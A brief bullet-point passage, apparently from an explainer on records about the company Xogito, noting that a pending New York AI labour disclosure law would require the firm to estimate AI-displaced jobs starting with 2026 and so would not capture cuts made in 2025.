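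- **A report under the AI Labor Information Act, if Hochul signs it.** This is the only record here that would have to include Xogito's own estimate of how many jobs AI had displaced or left unfilled. The first one would cover 2026, so it would miss any cuts made in 2025.
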